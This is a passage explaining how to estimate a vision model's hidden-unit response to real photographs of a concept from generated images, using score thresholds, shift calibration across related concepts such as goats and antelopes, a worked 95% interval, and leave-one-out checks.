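The guarantee holds for any score chosen in advance, so in principle the score could be a unit's activation. A researcher could use 15 volcano photographs and 1,000 generated images to look for a level that the unit exceeds on at least 95% of volcano photographs. The guarantee requires that no two synthetic scores be equal, and hidden units often output exactly zero, but Bashari and colleagues note that adding a tiny random amount to each score breaks the ties. They tested the method on image classification and on predicting numbers from tables of data, but not on hidden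 units.

### When no photographs exist

A researcher may have no photographs of a horse with antelope horns. The researcher can then only measure how the unit's response differs between generated images and photographs of related concepts, and assume that the difference is similar for the new concept.

Suppose a unit responds to horned animals, and photographs exist for eight related concepts, including goats, antelopes and ordinary horses. Suppose also that the unit's mean activation is higher on generated images than on photographs, and that this difference has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4 across the eight concepts. If the unit's mean activation on generated horses with antelope horns is 5.0, the estimate for photographs of such horses is 5.0 − 0.8 = 4.2.

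The uncertainty has to reflect how much the shift varies from concept to concept. With eight concepts, the 95% interval is

4.2 ± 2.36 × 0.4 × √(1 + 1/8),

or about 3.2 to 5.2. The factor 2.36 allows for having estimated the standard deviation from only eight values. If photographs of ordinary horses average 2.5, the interval supports the claim that horns raise the response. It doesn't support a claim that the unit would average above 4.

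If the shift grows or shrinks steadily with the activation, a fitted line with a gain and an offset will give better estimates than a constant shift. The line becomes unreliable if the new concept's activation lies outside the range of the related concepts' activations.

This kind of calibration is a proposal, and its main assumption is that the new concept's shift comes from the same distribution as the others. That is doubtful because a concept without photographs is probably also missing from the generator's training data, so the generator may draw it worse than it draws goats. The researcher can partly test the assumption by leaving out each related concept in turn and predicting the response to its photographs from the other seven. Unusual combinations that have photographs, such as a horse in a hat, make a harder and more relevant test than ordinary animals.

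It may be easier to make the missing photographs. Someone could attach artificial horns to a horse's bridle and photograph the horse from several angles, or paste horns from one photograph onto a horse in another. The pasted image has visible joins, but its textures come from a camera, so marks left by the generator can't explain the unit's response.
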